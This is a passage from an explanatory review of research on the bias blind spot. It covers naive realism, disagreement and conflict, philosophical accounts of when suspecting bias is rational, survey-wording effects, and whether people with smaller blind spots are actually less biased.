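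All of these strategy ratings ask people to report how they reached a judgement, and the introspection account itself gives reasons to distrust such reports. If people don't know how much they relied on introspection, their answers will predict the size of their blind spot poorly even if the account is correct. That makes the correlation of 0.11 less damaging to the account, but it also makes the earlier reversals less convincing.

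The correlation also concerns differences between people. If nearly everyone overvalues their own thoughts to about the same degree, that shared tendency could produce a gap in almost everyone but explain little about why some people have larger gaps than others. It doesn't explain, though, why Mandel and colleagues' participants reported using introspection equally for themselves and for others.

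The stronger evidence for the account comes from experiments that did not rely on such reports: those with the voters' written thoughts, the purple paper, and the observers who heard other people's thoughts and still saw bias. Mandel and colleagues did not repeat any of these experiments. Most of the experiments involved a particular judgement that someone had just made, while blind spot questionnaires usually cover general tendencies.

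Pronin and Kugler found that teaching students about the limits of introspection removed the gap between their ratings of themselves and of others on the usual kind of questionnaire, so trust in introspection may explain those general ratings too. But there is better evidence that it explains why the doctor is sure the gifts did not affect a particular prescription than why he rates himself as less biased in general.

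## Disagreement and the belief that one sees things as they are

Trust in introspection explains why people clear themselves of bias, but it does little to explain whom they suspect of it. A doctor who thinks that gifts swayed one colleague may never suspect another who took the same gifts but prescribes much as the doctor does. Naive realism would explain the difference, because people who think they simply see the facts have a reason to suspect anyone who disagrees with them.

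### How disagreement becomes an accusation

Pronin's review illustrates the reasoning with a welfare reform bill. Suppose that Nora supports the bill, and that her colleague Paul has heard the same facts and opposes it. Nora might reason like this:

1. I see the bill as it is, and I support it because of what is in it.
2. A fair person who knew the same facts would support it too.
3. Paul knows the same facts and opposes it.
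4. So something other than the facts, such as ideology or self-interest, has shaped Paul's view. He is biased.

Nora may not reach this conclusion at once. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross suggest that the most charitable response to disagreement is to think that the other person lacks information. Nora would then explain the bill to Paul and expect to win him over easily. She looks for a fault in him only when that fails. She may settle on a character trait, such as callousness, but bias is an easy explanation in politics because it has so many possible sources.

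Nora can take all of these steps without thinking highly of herself. She may believe that her intelligence is ordinary and that any fair person would see what she sees. She may also admit that she is often biased. But she can hardly hold a view while believing that bias has distorted it, because she would then correct the view until it seemed fair. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross concede that this is close to a tautology. Still, it means that whatever Nora currently believes looks fair to her, and a different view looks biased.

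An example with invented numbers shows how this creates a self-other gap. Suppose 20 percent of people are biased about a bill like this one, and that fair people reach the right answer 80 percent of the time and biased people 50 percent. Nora and Paul make up their minds separately, and Nora starts by giving herself and Paul the same 20 percent chance of being biased.

If she then assumes that her own answer is right, Paul's must be wrong. Of 1,000 people like Paul, 100 of the 200 biased ones and 160 of the 800 fair ones would get the answer wrong, 260 in all, so his chance of being biased is 100 / 260, or 38 percent. Of 1,000 people like Nora, 740 would get it right, and 100 of those would be biased, so her own chance of being biased is 100 / 740, or 14 percent.

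| What Nora assumes | Chance that Nora is biased | Chance that Paul is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, as they have not compared answers | 20% | 20% |
| They disagree, and either could be right | 26% | 26% |
| They disagree, and Nora is right | 14% | 38% |

Paul can do the same calculation and get 38 percent for Nora and 14 percent for himself. Neither began with a flattering view of themselves. The whole gap comes from each treating their own answer as correct.

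People find it hard to stop assuming that they see things as they are, perhaps because the assumption serves them well with ordinary objects. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross point out that people who have learned that colour depends partly on their senses still respond to colours as if they belonged to the objects themselves. Disputes about everyday matters, such as whether the thermostat is too high, are usually small. But naive realists are just as confident about welfare bills and wars, on which fair people disagree far more often.

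### Expecting fair people to agree

Several experiments have tested whether people assume that a fair person would agree with them. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), whose work Pronin, Gilovich and Ross review, asked buyers and sellers to put a price on the same item. Owning something tends to raise the price people put on it, a bias known as the endowment effect. Neither side recognised its influence, and each blamed the other's greed for the difference in price. Each also expected a neutral person to agree with their own valuation.

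People who hold a preference also tend to think it is more common than people with the opposite preference do. Someone who prefers Australian shiraz to Californian merlot will probably give a higher estimate of how many wine lovers prefer shiraz than a merlot drinker will. Gilovich (1990) found that this false consensus effect was larger for questions that people could interpret in different ways, such as whether they have difficulty controlling their temper, than for clear ones, such as whether they prefer watching football or basketball. People seem to forget that others may have understood the question differently.

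Believing that one sees things as they are also makes neutral people look biased. If Nora thinks the bill is plainly good, she will think a reporter who describes it as a mixture of good and bad favours the other side. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) studied this reaction to news coverage, and the 2002 questionnaire included it as one of its biases.

### Does suspicion grow with disagreement?

If naive realism contributes to the blind spot, people should see little bias in those who agree with them and more in those whose views are further from their own. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe two studies that tested this prediction.

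After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ross, Pronin and Lin asked people which of five positions on US policy towards Afghanistan was closest to their own. The positions ranged from all-out war against terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy and admitting past mistakes. Half of the participants then rated how much each of eight factors had influenced their own view, the position they found next most acceptable and the one they found least acceptable. Four factors were good reasons, such as knowledge of the region and the use of logic, and four were biases, such as wishful thinking and ideological rigidity. The other half rated other people who shared their position rather than rating themselves.

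People thought good reasons had strongly influenced their own position and biases had influenced it only weakly. They saw more bias and fewer good reasons behind the next most acceptable position, and the difference from their own position was much greater for the least acceptable one. Participants who judged people who shared their position rated them much as other participants rated themselves.

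This last result is the most useful for separating naive realism from vanity. People who want to feel superior could feel superior to their allies too, but here the gap between self and others disappeared when the others agreed with them. The evidence is not conclusive, because some participants rated themselves and others rated their allies, so nobody had to compare the two directly. People can also take pride in their own side, so praising their allies may be a way of praising themselves.

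In the other study, Ross, McGuire and Minson asked Stanford undergraduates for their opinions on ten subjects, including capital punishment, abortion and politicians such as Dick Cheney and Hillary Clinton. The researchers then gave each student another student's anonymous answers. The students rated how similar the two sets of opinions were and how much each set was based on good reasons and on biases.

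On average, the students thought they had better reasons and less bias than their peer. The more they disagreed with the peer, the less they thought good reasons outweighed biases in the peer's opinions (r = −0.47). Their ratings of their own reasons were less strongly correlated with disagreement (r = 0.26).

Most of the effect came from students denying that the peer had good reasons. Disagreement accounted for about a third of the variation in how good the peer's reasons seemed (r = −0.58), but only about 3 percent of the variation in how biased the peer seemed (r = 0.18). The students may have thought that the peer was ignorant or had not given the subject much thought, which is a milder criticism than bias. Because the students themselves rated how similar the opinions were, a low opinion of the peer's reasons may also have made the peer's views seem more different from their own.

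Studies of real political disputes give similar results. Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, asked Americans and Canadians why President George W. Bush had gone to war in Iraq. Opponents of the war attributed more selfish motives to him than supporters did. Their disagreement with him may have led them to see his motives this way, but they may also have opposed the war because they thought his motives were selfish, which would be a good reason to oppose it.

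That objection is weaker against the other two studies. In one, people judged the motives behind ordinary citizens' opinions about the war, and again saw worse motives in those who disagreed with them. In the other, Reeder and colleagues found the same bias on other issues, such as abortion and gay marriage, but mainly among people highly involved in the issue.

So disagreement alone does not seem to be enough. This is consistent with naive realism, because people who care little about a subject may not be confident that they see it as it is. Reeder and colleagues discuss two other explanations. People may defend a group they identify with, or they may justify their opinion by finding fault with those who reject it. Both tendencies would also be strongest among highly involved people.

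In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto et al. (2018) asked visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Members of each party thought the average member of the other was substantially more biased. At least one party was therefore wrong about which side is more biased, though each could still be right that the other side is biased. As their title suggests, Ditto and colleagues think bias exists on both sides.

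### Disagreement or dislike?

People often dislike those who disagree with them, so the suspicion of bias may come from the dislike. In the first experiment of Walker and colleagues' *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026), participants rated themselves as considerably less biased than both the average survey respondent and someone they knew and disliked, but not less biased than someone they knew and liked.

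The other two experiments involved Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated themselves as somewhat less biased than members of their own party, but much less biased than members of the other party. In all three experiments, Walker and colleagues found that participants' feelings about the person they were judging statistically accounted for how the blind spot's size varied with that person.

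The result for people they liked matches the 2002 survey in which Stanford students rated their parents about as unbiased as themselves. It also suggests that participants in the Afghanistan survey may have thought well of people who shared their position simply because they felt warmly towards them, which would not involve naive realism.

But the statistical analysis cannot show whether the dislike or the perception of bias came first. People may see bias in those they dislike, or dislike those they consider biased, and long experience of disagreeing with someone could produce both. In a better test, researchers would tell people that a friend disagrees with them and that someone they dislike agrees. If naive realism causes the suspicion of bias, people should suspect the friend more than usual and the person they dislike less.

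Liking also affects which side people take. In one study in Cynthia McPherson Frantz's *I AM Being Fair*, people assumed that their own reading of a conflict was fair and unaffected by whom they liked, but saw those who disagreed as unfair and biased. In another, Frantz led participants to favour the person they liked, and they still reported that liking had not influenced them. So a person may side with a friend out of friendship, believe that the facts decided it, and then accuse the friend's opponent of ignoring them.

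### The conflict spiral

Pronin's review describes how suspicions of bias can make a disagreement spiral. Each side takes the other's harshness as further proof of bias and responds in kind, thinking it is only defending itself. Pronin gives the Arab-Israeli conflict as an example, since each act of aggression there seems to follow one by the other side.

Suspicion leads to harshness because there is little point in reasoning with someone whom reasons do not move. According to Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, people in a conflict may decide that their opponents are only bargaining and don't believe their own arguments, or that they are sincere. Sincerity can seem worse, because then negotiation looks useless and force looks like the only way to a just outcome.

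*Bombing versus negotiating* (Pronin, Kennedy and Butsch, 2006) reports experiments in which people who saw terrorists as biased were more likely to favour force. Participants read descriptions of terrorists whose decisions were either rational and objective or irrational and biased. Their views of whether the terrorists could reason, rather than their feelings towards the terrorists, accounted for the difference in what they favoured. Some of the materials that changed how rational the terrorists seemed were presented as news reports.

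The descriptions combined bias with irrationality, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary disputes. Paul may be biased about the welfare bill and still keep a bargain. An enemy who cannot reason at all might not keep one, so someone who believes an enemy is like this has some reason to doubt diplomacy. The participants' preference for force may therefore have been sensible given what they had read. In a real conflict, the mistake would usually be to believe such a description too readily.

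Pronin's review cites other research on the same part of the spiral. Epley and colleagues (2006) used a commons dilemma, a game in which players share a resource that runs out if they take too much. Players who thought about how self-interest might sway the others behaved more selfishly. In work that was unpublished at the time of the review, Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that negotiators who saw their opponent as biased became more competitive, even when they lost money or other gains as a result. Pronin and Kathleen Kennedy found that people acted more aggressively toward an opponent who seemed biased, and that the opponent then acted more aggressively toward them.

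Kennedy and Pronin's *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008) later presented evidence for the whole spiral, in which people who disagree see each other as biased and therefore act in ways that escalate the conflict. This makes Pronin's case stronger than it was when her review appeared. But conflicts between nations also involve land, money and past deaths, and experiments cannot show how much perceived bias adds to these. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross claim only that errors of judgement aggravate and prolong conflicts that have historical and economic roots.

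Opponents also tend to exaggerate how far apart they are. Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross (1995) found that people overestimated the differences between the two sides on issues such as abortion and affirmative action. Partisans underestimated how much the other side, and even their own, had doubts and saw merit in opposing arguments. Sherman and colleagues (2003) found that partisans in the affirmative action debate who saw their opponents' real answers were more interested in negotiating than those who had only their assumptions about those answers.

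### When the conclusion is sound

People who suspect others of bias are sometimes right. Three philosophers have examined what a person like Nora is entitled to conclude when someone equally well informed disagrees with her.

Thomas Kelly defends part of her reasoning. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. To judge that Paul has departed from the truth, Nora needs a view of what the truth is, and she can only use her own. Kelly concludes that calling others biased depends on one's own perspective, which helps to explain why people see more bias in those who disagree with them and why someone accused of bias so often returns the accusation. He also argues that a person is sometimes rationally committed to thinking that those who disagree are biased, even without knowing how they arrived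 at their views.

Nora believes that the bill will reduce poverty and Paul does not, so she must believe that he is wrong. One error does not make him biased, because fair people make mistakes. But suppose that they have also disagreed about housing, schools and pensions, and that each time Nora thought Paul underrated what public spending can achieve. If she keeps her own views, she can't easily treat all his errors as accidents. For the same reason, Paul has to conclude that Nora always overrates public spending. On Kelly's account, both may be reasoning consistently, without vanity or carelessness, although they cannot both be right about the bill.

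Nora's conclusion about Paul also depends on how sure she is of her opinion of the bill. In the numerical example, Paul's chance of being biased is 38 percent if she is certain that she is right, 31 percent if she is 70 percent sure, and 26 percent if she is 50 percent sure.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that Nora should be as confident in her answer as she would have been, before considering the bill, that she would be right if she and Paul disagreed. If she thought they were equally good judges, that confidence is 50 percent. Paul's disagreement then gives her no reason to trust her own answer more than his, and she should think they are equally likely to be the biased one.

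Elga argues that people may not give their own verdicts extra weight merely because the verdicts are theirs, since they could then conclude without evidence that they are the better judges. Suppose that Nora and Paul disagree about five bills in a row, nobody ever checks the answers, and a person who is biased about one bill is biased about all of them. If Nora counts every disagreement as Paul's mistake, her estimate of the chance that he is biased rises from 20 to 96 percent, and her estimate for herself falls to 2 percent. Paul could reach the opposite conclusion in the same way. Elga finds it absurd that either of them could decide they are by far the better judge without any test of their judgment.

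Elga's rule is less demanding in political disputes than it may seem. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions, so she never considered Beth an equally good judge. The rule therefore does not require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

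If Nora and Paul also disagree about housing, schools and pensions, the same exception applies to them. Nora may then use her opinions on schools to judge how reliable Paul is on welfare. A critic can fairly ask why those opinions deserve more trust than her opinion of the bill. If nobody has checked them either, she is still indirectly judging Paul by whether he agrees with her.

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them. He asks how often this makes it rational to keep a belief that others dispute. Debunkers need evidence that their opponents are biased and also reason to think that they are less biased than those opponents. Research on the blind spot shows that people are poor at this comparison, so debunking is much harder to do well than it seems.

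Suppose Nora supports a bill that Paul opposes, and she accuses him of following his party. If her own party supports the bill, the accusation applies equally to her and gives her no reason to prefer her own view. But if Paul's brother owns a firm that the bill would harm, and Nora has no such interest, she has a reason to suspect Paul of bias that does not depend on her opinion of the bill.

If the brother's firm raises Paul's initial chance of being biased from 20 to 50 percent, his disagreement with Nora raises it further to 58 percent, compared with 23 percent for her. But the chance that Nora is right about the bill is only about 61 percent, because biased people in the example still get the answer right half the time.

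### Disagreement as evidence of bias

Elga and Ballantyne give Nora reasons for caution, but she need not ignore the disagreement. In the example, a single disagreement raises each person's chance of being biased from 20 to 26 percent, even if Nora gives her own answer no special weight. After five disagreements in a row, the chance is 47 percent for each, and there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of them is biased. Repeated disagreement between equally informed people is therefore evidence of bias, though it does not show which of them is biased.

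Disagreement is stronger evidence of bias on easy questions, such as a sum or a rule that both people accept, than on hard ones. If fair people get a question right 95 percent of the time, they seldom disagree, and a single disagreement raises the chance that each person is biased from 20 to 42 percent. If fair people are right only 60 percent of the time, a disagreement raises it only to 21 percent. Welfare reform and war are hard questions on which fair people can easily disagree, but these are the disputes in which people are quick to accuse each other of bias.

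The figures also apply only if Nora and Paul are answering the same question. If she is asking whether the bill will reduce poverty and he is asking whether the country can afford it, they may not disagree about any fact. Gilovich's findings on the false consensus effect suggest that people often overlook this possibility. Two people who have read the same file may also take different facts from it or weigh the evidence differently. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed that people on opposite sides of an issue could each become more convinced after seeing the same mixed evidence.

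To find out which of them is more likely to be biased, Nora needs evidence from outside the argument. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross suggest that people have most reason to doubt themselves when they disagree with a whole group, especially one that is better informed and holds a variety of views. Suppose that three colleagues, each as reliable as Nora and Paul, study the bill independently and all side with her. Paul's chance of being biased then becomes 37 percent and hers 15 percent. These are almost the same figures she reached by assuming she was right, but now independent evidence supports them. If the three side with Paul, the figures are reversed. If they all belong to her party and follow its line, she learns very little from their agreement.

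## Does the wording of the surveys create the gap?

Vanity, trust in introspection and naive realism are all psychological explanations of the blind spot. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from the questionnaires instead. If they are right, people may not be very wrong about themselves, and training them to see their own biases would be largely wasted effort.

### What participants read before they answer

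Questionnaire items usually open with a claim about people in general. Mandel and colleagues' first experiment used Scopelliti and colleagues' descriptions, several of which begin "Psychologists have claimed that some people show". The item on race includes the stronger claim that research has found an unconscious tendency to be less generous to people of a different race, and that this tendency affects "everyone from doctors to taxi drivers".

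In conversation, people normally assume that what they hear is true and relevant. Suppose Rosa reads in a survey that people take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances, and is then asked how much the average respondent does this. She has good reason to give a high rating, because a low one would contradict what the researchers have just told her. But she can consistently believe that people in general take too much credit and that she does not, so she may rate herself lower without making a mistake.

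This reasoning can justify Rosa's answer, but it can't show that a whole group is right. Suppose 100 people read that 70 in every 100 people show a bias, and 70 of them do. If 60 say they don't, at least 30 are wrong, however reasonable each answer sounds. All 60 could be right only if the description exaggerated how common the bias is. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, the descriptions were at least partly true of their readers, because the 404 participants, as a group, showed all six biases when tested.

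Someone who knows only that 70 in 100 people show a bias should put their own chance of showing it at 70 percent. They should go lower only if something sets them apart, and for most biases their main evidence is introspection, which is weak. So the wording of the surveys may explain why people rate others as highly biased, but something else, such as vanity or trust in introspection, has to explain why they don't rate themselves the same way.

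### Two predictions

Mandel and colleagues predicted that if participants take their ratings of others from the description, those ratings should vary less than their self-ratings. Because the description says that people are biased, more participants should also rate others above the midpoint of the seven-point scale than rate themselves above it. Both predictions held in both experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
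|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ratings of others | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Standard deviation of self-ratings | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Participants who placed others above the midpoint | 74.4% | 77.7% |
| Participants who placed themselves above the midpoint | 49.6% | 61.9% |

These results only weakly support the wording explanation, because both patterns would probably appear even if the wording had no effect. Everyone rates the same average respondent, but each self-rating is about a different person. If all 653 people in the first experiment had judged perfectly, they would have given identical ratings of the average respondent, and their self-ratings would have differed as much as the people themselves did. People also know more about themselves than about an average stranger, which gives them more reason to depart from the description when they rate themselves.

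The midpoint result follows almost automatically from the gap. If the ratings had followed a bell curve with the means and standard deviations that Mandel and colleagues report, about 77 percent of participants in each experiment would have rated others above the midpoint, and about 56 percent in the first and 61 percent in the second would have rated themselves above it. The actual figures are similar, except that somewhat fewer participants in the first experiment rated themselves above the midpoint. Vanity, or anything else that makes people rate themselves lower than they rate others, could produce the same numbers.

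If participants were repeating what they had read, items that made stronger claims should have produced higher ratings of others. But of the fourteen items, the one about "everyone from doctors to taxi drivers" produced the lowest rating of the average respondent (4.48). The seven items that attribute the bias to "some people" had an average rating of others of 4.78 and a gap of 0.49. The seven that attribute it to "people" without qualification had an average rating of 4.70 and a gap of 0.55.

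This comparison is only suggestive. The two sets of items describe different biases, and participants may have hesitated to call the average person racist regardless of what the researchers claimed. Several of the "some people" items also use "people" without "some" later on, so the difference in wording is slight.

### Clues in the 2002 surveys

Mandel and colleagues find support for their explanation in the first survey by Pronin and colleagues, where students rated a parent about as biased as themselves. Mandel and colleagues point out that a claim about people in general does not show whether the same is true of a parent, whom the student knows well, or of the student.

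Pronin and colleagues thought that the students' modesty was specific to family members. They rejected the explanation that people judge real individuals more kindly than hypothetical ones, because a gap also appeared in the second survey, where students rated their classmates. This result doesn't answer Mandel and colleagues, since the students rated an average classmate, not a particular one.

Affection is a better alternative explanation. In *Everyone I don't like is biased*, participants saw themselves as considerably less biased than an acquaintance they disliked. The conversational explanation doesn't account for this gap, because a general claim doesn't settle whether a particular acquaintance is biased either. Mandel and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Klar, Medding and Sarel in which people were about as optimistic about a close friend's future as about their own, and more optimistic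 about the friend's than about the average peer's, when the events were controllable. The parent ratings may reflect the same generosity towards people one is close to.

The other clue is that the second survey changed "people" to "some people". Pronin and colleagues thought the old wording pressed students to rate their peers, and perhaps themselves, as highly susceptible. So they had noticed a version of the problem twenty years before Mandel and colleagues raised it.

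Ratings of others fell much more than self-ratings, which roughly fits the conversational explanation. But the comparison group changed too, and a gap remained even with the milder wording.

The airport survey also used "some people", with the same kind of description for every bias, but travellers showed a gap only for the more undesirable half of the biases. Unless some descriptions made a stronger claim than others, that difference has to come from what people were willing or able to see in themselves.

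### Gaps without the claim

The objection applies less to judgements of a particular person, because participants can't answer by repeating a claim about the average. In an experiment by Pronin and colleagues, for example, paired students saw more bias in their partner's opinion of a test than in their own. The researchers had described the bias beforehand, but as something that "some people" show, which applied equally to both students.

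A cleaner test leaves out the claim. In *Bias in bias recognition*, Qi Wang and Hee Jin Jeon gave 1,014 online workers 16 short scenarios. In one, a professor named Nancy evaluates Bill, a job candidate she knows and likes, who has published about as much as the rest of the department. Some participants predicted how productive Nancy would consider Bill. The others read the same story with "you" in place of Nancy and predicted how productive they would consider him.

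The scenarios did not say that liking someone distorts judgement, or that people are biased. Each participant made predictions only about themselves or only about others, so nobody was asked to compare the two. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers meant a judgement in line with earlier opinions, predictions averaged 0.26 for others and 0.02 for themselves, so participants expected their own opinions to have practically no effect. The difference is small in points but larger relative to the spread of answers (d = 0.43).

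The same participants also rated ten statements about people in general, such as "People see what they want to see". The paper does not report whether they did this before or after the scenarios. If they rated the statements first, the statements could have suggested that people are biased. But some had the opposite meaning, and participants were free to disagree with any of them, so the hint would have been much weaker than a report of what psychologists have found.

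In a second study, 1,004 people predicted choices that might reflect prejudice. For example, they predicted whether they or someone called Sterling would choose Tom or Emily, two highly recommended neurologists. Participants expected others to make the prejudiced choice more often than they would themselves. The size of this gap (d) was 0.60 for social class, 0.44 for sex, 0.43 for age and 0.20 for race. Shame could explain some of the gap, since people may not want to predict that they would discriminate, but the wording of a bias description could not.

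Mattavelli and colleagues also avoided the problem, as they note, by asking for forecasts about repeated statements without saying that repetition makes statements more believable. Among the 463 first answers, forecasts for oneself and for another participant differed by about d = 0.41.

The table lists these results beside Mandel and colleagues' published values. All of the d values measure the gap relative to the spread of the ratings, so they are roughly comparable.

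| Study | Did participants read that people show the bias? | Who the "other" was | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Yes | Average respondent | 0.45 |
| Mandel and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Yes | Average respondent | 0.40 |
| *Bias in bias recognition*, earlier opinions | No | Named characters | 0.43 |
| *Bias in bias recognition*, prejudice | No | Named characters | 0.20 to 0.60 |
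| Mattavelli and colleagues, first answers | No | Another participant | 0.41 |

Gaps therefore appear without the claim, and they are about as large as the ones Mandel and colleagues found. The similar sizes may be a coincidence, because the tasks have little in common.

The results are more consistent with one of Mandel and colleagues' predictions. Without the claim, ratings of others were no longer more alike than self-ratings. They varied more than self-ratings in the scenario study (a standard deviation of 0.66 against 0.46) and about as much in the repetition experiments. This would be expected if the claim makes ratings of others more alike, but respondents also have to imagine more when they rate a single person than when they rate an average.

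### Rating oneself and others side by side

Wang and Jeon's third study makes the answer less clear. The 1,009 participants read scenarios about two characters with opposite opinions. In one scenario, Steve dislikes his colleague Sarah and Bob likes her, and each judges whether her donation to a good cause was generous. Some participants took Steve's place and made predictions for themselves and Bob, while the rest made predictions for Steve and Bob.

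Participants who took Steve's place expected about as much bias in themselves (1.11) as in Bob (1.14), and Wang and Jeon concluded that the gap dissipates when people consider both sides together. But participants who judged both Steve and Bob saw more bias in Steve's role (1.46) than in Bob's (1.30), so the two roles were not equivalent. After allowing for that difference of 0.16, the people who took Steve's place still favoured themselves by about 0.19 points. Comparing the two groups' ratings, 1.46 for Steve and 1.11 for oneself, gives a gap of 0.35, so answering side by side seems to have roughly halved the gap without removing it.

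Most blind spot questionnaires ask the same person about both self and others, and they reliably find a gap. Studies that did this without first claiming that people are biased found a smaller or less reliable gap. Mattavelli and colleagues, for example, found a clear gap in only one of their three experiments. The claim may therefore widen the gap when people answer both questions, even though a gap exists without it. This is a guess, because these studies also differ from the questionnaires in many other ways.

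### An experiment that would settle it

Mandel and colleagues did not vary the wording and left further tests of their explanation to future research. Cruz and Mata later showed that the description of a bias can change the size of the gap, but they varied how good the bias sounded, not whether the description said people have it.

An experiment could settle whether the wording creates the gap by describing the same biases in three ways and randomly giving each participant one version. The first would say, as the surveys usually do, that psychologists have found the tendency in most people. The second would describe the behaviour without saying how common it is, and the third would say that psychologists have found it in only a few people. Some participants would rate only themselves and others only the average participant in the study, so the two average ratings should match if there is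 no blind spot.

If people mainly repeat what they read, their ratings of others should drop sharply from the usual description to the bare one, and again with the third, while their self-ratings should hardly change. The gap would then nearly vanish with the bare description and might reverse with the third. If the blind spot does not depend on the wording, the gap should be about as large with the bare description as with the usual one.

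If the bare description shrank the gap without removing it, the difference would show how much of the usual gap the claim adds. If ratings vary as much as they did in Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, each of the six groups would need about 570 people, or some 3,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the bare description halves the gap. The scenario and repetition studies make it unlikely that the gap would vanish.

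## Are people with a smaller blind spot less biased?

Some people have much larger gaps than others, whatever the surveys' wording adds to the average gap. A person with a small gap might judge better because she knows her weaknesses and guards against them. But someone with a large gap might also judge better, and be right that she is less biased than most. Ben, the invented example, had the largest gap even though he rated both himself and his group correctly.

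To find out whether people with a smaller blind spot are less biased, researchers have to test them for the same biases they rate in themselves and others. So far, the size of a person's blind spot has proved a very poor guide to how biased that person is.

### Intelligence and the classic reasoning errors

*Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) examined this question for errors of reasoning. Students rated themselves as less prone than others to each of six classic biases, including anchoring, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out), base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be likelier than one alone). They also worked on problems designed to bring out these biases.

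The researchers measured students' ability and thinking style in four ways. Students reported their scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They also filled out two questionnaires, one on how much they enjoyed hard thinking and one on how willing they were to weigh evidence against their own beliefs.

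All four measures correlated positively with the blind spot, so the more able and more reflective students tended to claim a larger advantage over other people. But students with larger blind spots were generally no less biased in their answers to the problems, either overall or on the particular bias in question.

The journalist Jonah Lehrer reported in the *New Yorker* that the study by West and colleagues showed that clever people are more prone to thinking errors. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and colleagues twice say most biases are weaker in cleverer people. They found only that cleverer people did not have a smaller blind spot.

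### Two patterns behind one correlation

The SAT scores were a weak point in this research, because someone who exaggerates her score may also exaggerate her freedom from bias. Mandel and colleagues therefore tested ability directly, with eight reasoning problems in their first experiment and ten in the second. Ability correlated with the blind spot at 0.20 in both experiments, so it accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in people's blind spots. Open-minded thinking correlated with the blind spot at 0.16 and 0.19.

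The two results look like a clean replication until one separates the ratings.

| Correlation of ability with | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rating of oneself | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Rating of others | −0.02 | 0.20 |

An example with invented numbers shows how the blind spot score hides this. Suppose two studies each split their participants into a more able half and a less able half. The less able half gives the same ratings in both studies.

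| Group | Self | Average other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able half, both studies | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Abler half, first study | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Abler half, second study | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

In both studies, the blind spot is twice as large in the more able half of participants as in the less able half. In the first, both halves give the average person the same bias rating, but the more able half rates itself as less biased than the other half does, which could be accurate. In the second, the two halves give themselves the same rating but disagree about the average person, so at least one half is wrong.

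The switch between the real experiments is too large to be due to chance. In the second experiment, most of the biases were errors of reasoning, and participants worked through the bias problems and the ability test before they rated anyone. Either difference might have changed how the more able participants saw other people, but the data can't show which did.

### Did the abler people have a point?

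In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues also tested participants for all six biases they had rated. Each participant saw one of two versions of each problem, and the difference between the two groups' answers showed how strong the bias was. In the anchoring problem, for example, answers averaged about 190 in one version and 845 in the other.

More able people showed less anchoring, less outcome bias and less belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. Ability made no clear difference to the self-serving bias, the halo effect or the conjunction fallacy. So more able people had some grounds for thinking themselves less biased, at least on reasoning problems. But lower actual bias did not explain the link between ability and the blind spot for anchoring, outcome bias or belief bias.

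They also checked whether people with a larger blind spot for a given bias showed less of that bias. Of the six biases, this was true only for the halo effect (p = 0.021), where people who claimed to be less biased than others were right to some extent. However, if none of the six relationships were real, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of at least one result this strong.

The other five results rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Because each participant saw only one version of each problem, the researchers had no good measure of how biased any individual was. Any real relationship is also likely to be small. If ability correlates at 0.30 with resisting a bias and at 0.20 with the blind spot, and nothing else connects the blind spot with resisting the bias, the two would correlate at only 0.06. A study would need about 2,200 people to have a good chance of detecting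 a correlation that small, and Mandel and colleagues had 404.

The repetition experiment by Mattavelli and colleagues measured individual bias better, because each participant judged forty statements. It too found almost no relationship between the blind spot and the bias itself.

### Who has a large blind spot?

Scopelliti and colleagues compared their fourteen-item scale with a wide range of tests and personality questionnaires. The table gives a selection.

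| Test or trait | People | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| SAT maths score, self-reported | 248 | −0.13 |
| SAT verbal score, self-reported | 248 | 0.10 |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | 260 | 0.16 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, 12 puzzles | 101 | −0.23 |
| Six tests of decision-making skill | 100 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Self-esteem | 260 | 0.15 |
| Sense of superiority | 260 | −0.02 |
| Narcissism | 260 | 0.04 |
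| Openness to experience | 98 | 0.33 |

The university's press release, *Researchers find everyone has a bias blind spot* (2015), described the blind spot as unrelated to intelligence, self-esteem and general personality. This is a slight overstatement, because several of the correlations are small but statistically significant. People with larger blind spots had slightly higher self-esteem. They were also more inclined to claim that they recognised names and terms on lists that included invented ones, such as "plates of parallax" (a correlation of magnitude 0.25 among 102 people). Vanity may contribute to both results, but it is probably not the main reason why some people have larger blind spots, because narcissists and people who feel superior did not have noticeably larger ones.

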